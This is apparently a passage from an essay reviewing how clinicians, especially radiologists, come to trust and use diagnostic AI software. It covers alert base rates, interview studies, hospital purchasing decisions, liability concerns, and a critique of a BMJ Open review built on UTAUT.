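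The complaints about false alarms could arise even with accurate software, because most head scans show no bleeding. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the software detects 90% of these and correctly clears 95% of the rest. It will raise 27 correct alerts and about 49 false ones. The software is right on almost 95% of all scans, but nearly two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. A radiologist who judges it by its alerts will therefore think much less of it than a manager who has read only the accuracy figure.

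Only 3% of the American radiologists said they trusted the AI when it disagreed with them, yet the German radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts that contradicted their reading. The two systems differ, and the German alerts appeared only for highly suspicious images. Accepting an alert also commits the radiologist to little, since colleagues discuss the case before anyone recalls the woman. People may act on advice they do not fully trust if checking it is easy and ignoring it could mean missing a cancer.

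Clinicians may also gain little from accurate software when its use is optional. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared X-ray reports at a Budapest hospital before and after radiologists could consult a fracture detection tool. The radiologists found 89% of fractures in November 2023, without the tool, and 90% in February 2024, when they could use it, but the difference was not significant. In the second period, the AI alone found 93.5%, including 57 fractures that the reports missed. The study did not separate the films on which radiologists had consulted the AI from the others, so they may have overlooked its findings or seen and rejected them. If they overlooked the findings, a better screen layout might be enough, but if they rejected them, the hospital would need to provide training.

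Few researchers have examined whether trust in AI changes what clinicians do. Of the 57 studies in the 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported increases in trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, but only 11 reported positive changes in clinicians' observed behaviour, such as accepting more of the AI's recommendations or asking for fewer second opinions.

### How clinicians come to rely on a system

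In interviews, radiologists describe learning about AI by comparing it with their own work. When those interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) used software for chest X-rays, they looked at the film, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI, and then returned to the film to compare the two. One said it was "like playing a spot-the-difference game". Agreement reassured them, while an unexpected finding made them look again.

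A radiologist who compares the AI's reading with her own gets new evidence about the software with every image, which may explain how she can come to rely on it without understanding much about how it works. But her own reading may be wrong. Her trust will rise if both miss the same small tumour, and fall if the AI finds a tumour that she wrongly dismisses. Only later scans, laboratory results or a colleague's opinion can correct these errors.

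Radiologists at a hospital in Brisbane used their software in a similar way. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* reports on 43 interviews from before, during and after the software was introduced for chest CT scans. One consultant usually wrote the report before looking at the AI's output and tended not to change it afterwards. Another compared the software to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong" (a registrar is a doctor in specialist training). Others found it useful as a final check in complicated cases, and this use became more common over time, though some radiologists stopped looking at the output altogether.

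Colleagues also influenced how clinicians learned to use and trust these tools. The Brisbane radiologists received no structured training when the software arrived, so they learned by trial and error and from one another. The Kenyan clinicians who used a generative AI adviser said that support from colleagues had helped them trust it. Physicians in the AMA survey, however, rated recommendations from colleagues and leaders as less important for adoption than proof of safety or protection of patients' data. These ratings reflect what physicians believe would influence them, and they may underestimate how much they learn from colleagues.

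This kind of learning requires repeated use of the same software. In Brisbane, many doctors used it only intermittently because of high turnover and rotating rosters. Only nine people gave interviews at more than one stage, so some of the apparent change in opinion may be due to different people answering.

### Decisions made by the hospital

TAM and UTAUT leave out the hospital's decision to buy the software. In a hypothetical group of 200 radiologists, half intend to use an AI tool and half do not. Their hospitals decide whether to buy it without considering these intentions, and half of each group get access, so 50 radiologists who intend to use the tool cannot.

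| Radiologists | With access | Users among them | Without access | Users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who intend to use it | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 who do not | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Among radiologists with access, intention and use correlate at 0.41. Across all 200 radiologists, they correlate at only 0.22, while access and use correlate at 0.65. A researcher who surveys only hospitals that own the software will find that beliefs matter but cannot see that the hospital's decision to buy it matters more. If a hospital makes the tool compulsory and everyone complies, intention will no longer predict use there.

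Cost affects whether hospitals and clinics buy diagnostic AI. In the survey that AuntMinnie reported, breast radiologists named the cost of implementation most often as a barrier to AI (53.3%). A Brisbane consultant would have been indifferent to the software if it were free, but could not see its value if the hospital was paying a significant amount. Individual doctors seldom pay for such software themselves, so their ratings of its usefulness do not show whether they would choose it over another nurse or scanner. Most doctors in the AMA survey still wanted a say in adopting AI, with 55% wanting their practice to consult them and another 30% wanting to be responsible for the decision.

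The difference between voluntary and compulsory use is often unclear. One Brisbane consultant described radiologists' attitude as "if it's on a screen, you have to comment on it". The consultant's colleagues felt that ignoring the AI's images was legally risky, so they looked at them without needing a manager's order.

Concern about legal liability can make clinicians either more or less likely to defer to AI. About a third of the radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which gives them a reason to follow advice they distrust. Radiologists in Brisbane were more inclined to keep control themselves because they were uncertain who would be liable for the software's mistakes. Physicians in the AMA survey ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory measures that might increase their trust in AI and make them more likely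 to adopt it.

Software also has to fit into the working day. Danish emergency staff were highly satisfied with their fracture tool, but its analysis took eight minutes on average. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* suggests that this delay may be the main barrier to using it. One Brisbane consultant held back finished reports for hours in case the AI produced something new. Antonopoulos quotes a researcher from a study presented to the Radiological Society of North America in 2025: "If the best AI is not on time, it is worthless." Gitau, Yaseen and colleagues, who did fieldwork at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya, attribute the low use of AI in radiology largely to a mismatch between what the products offer and the problems staff face.

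UTAUT covers some of this under facilitating conditions, but researchers normally measure these by asking individuals whether they feel supported. In a 2026 survey of health care professionals in Saudi Arabia, *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, 71.6% were willing to adopt AI, but only 37.0% thought their organisation provided adequate resources for it. Many of those willing to adopt it may therefore be unable to do so. Within a single hospital, everyone has the same software and technical support, so differences in these answers mostly reflect differences between people, and a survey there cannot show how much the support itself matters.

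### The BMJ Open review

Scipion, Manchester and colleagues (2025) give organisational support more prominence in their *BMJ Open* review, *Barriers to and facilitators of clinician acceptance and use of artificial intelligence*. The review examined 46 studies published between 2010 and August 2023. Performance expectancy and facilitating conditions came up most often in primary care, specialist clinics and advanced hospitals, and in both richer and poorer countries. Both factors could help or hinder adoption, depending, for example, on whether good training was available.

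Scipion and colleagues suggest that these two factors may be "universal determinants" of acceptance. They base this on the number of studies that mentioned each factor, which does not measure how strongly either one affects use. The reviewers also sorted the findings under UTAUT's four headings before looking for anything else, and many of the original researchers may have asked about the same four topics. The review covers hypothetical AI as well as working systems, and it did not assess the quality of the studies. Only three of the 46 studies were conducted exclusively in low-income or middle-income countries, which is too few to support a universal claim.

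The reviewers found other influences in 24 of the 46 studies, including legal and ethical worries, clinicians' involvement in designing the system, and how well the software connects with other systems. UTAUT has no separate factor for most of these. Only one study examined whether clinicians' personal characteristics, such as age or experience, change the effect of any factor.

None of the studies of deployed systems described above surveyed clinicians about their trust and compared each person's answers with a log of that person's actions. A hospital could do this by surveying its radiologists before installing the software, then using code numbers to match their answers to a year of recorded use. If researchers included several hospitals, some that make the software optional and some that build it into every reading, they could also estimate how much of the variation in use depends on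 the radiologist and how much on the hospital.
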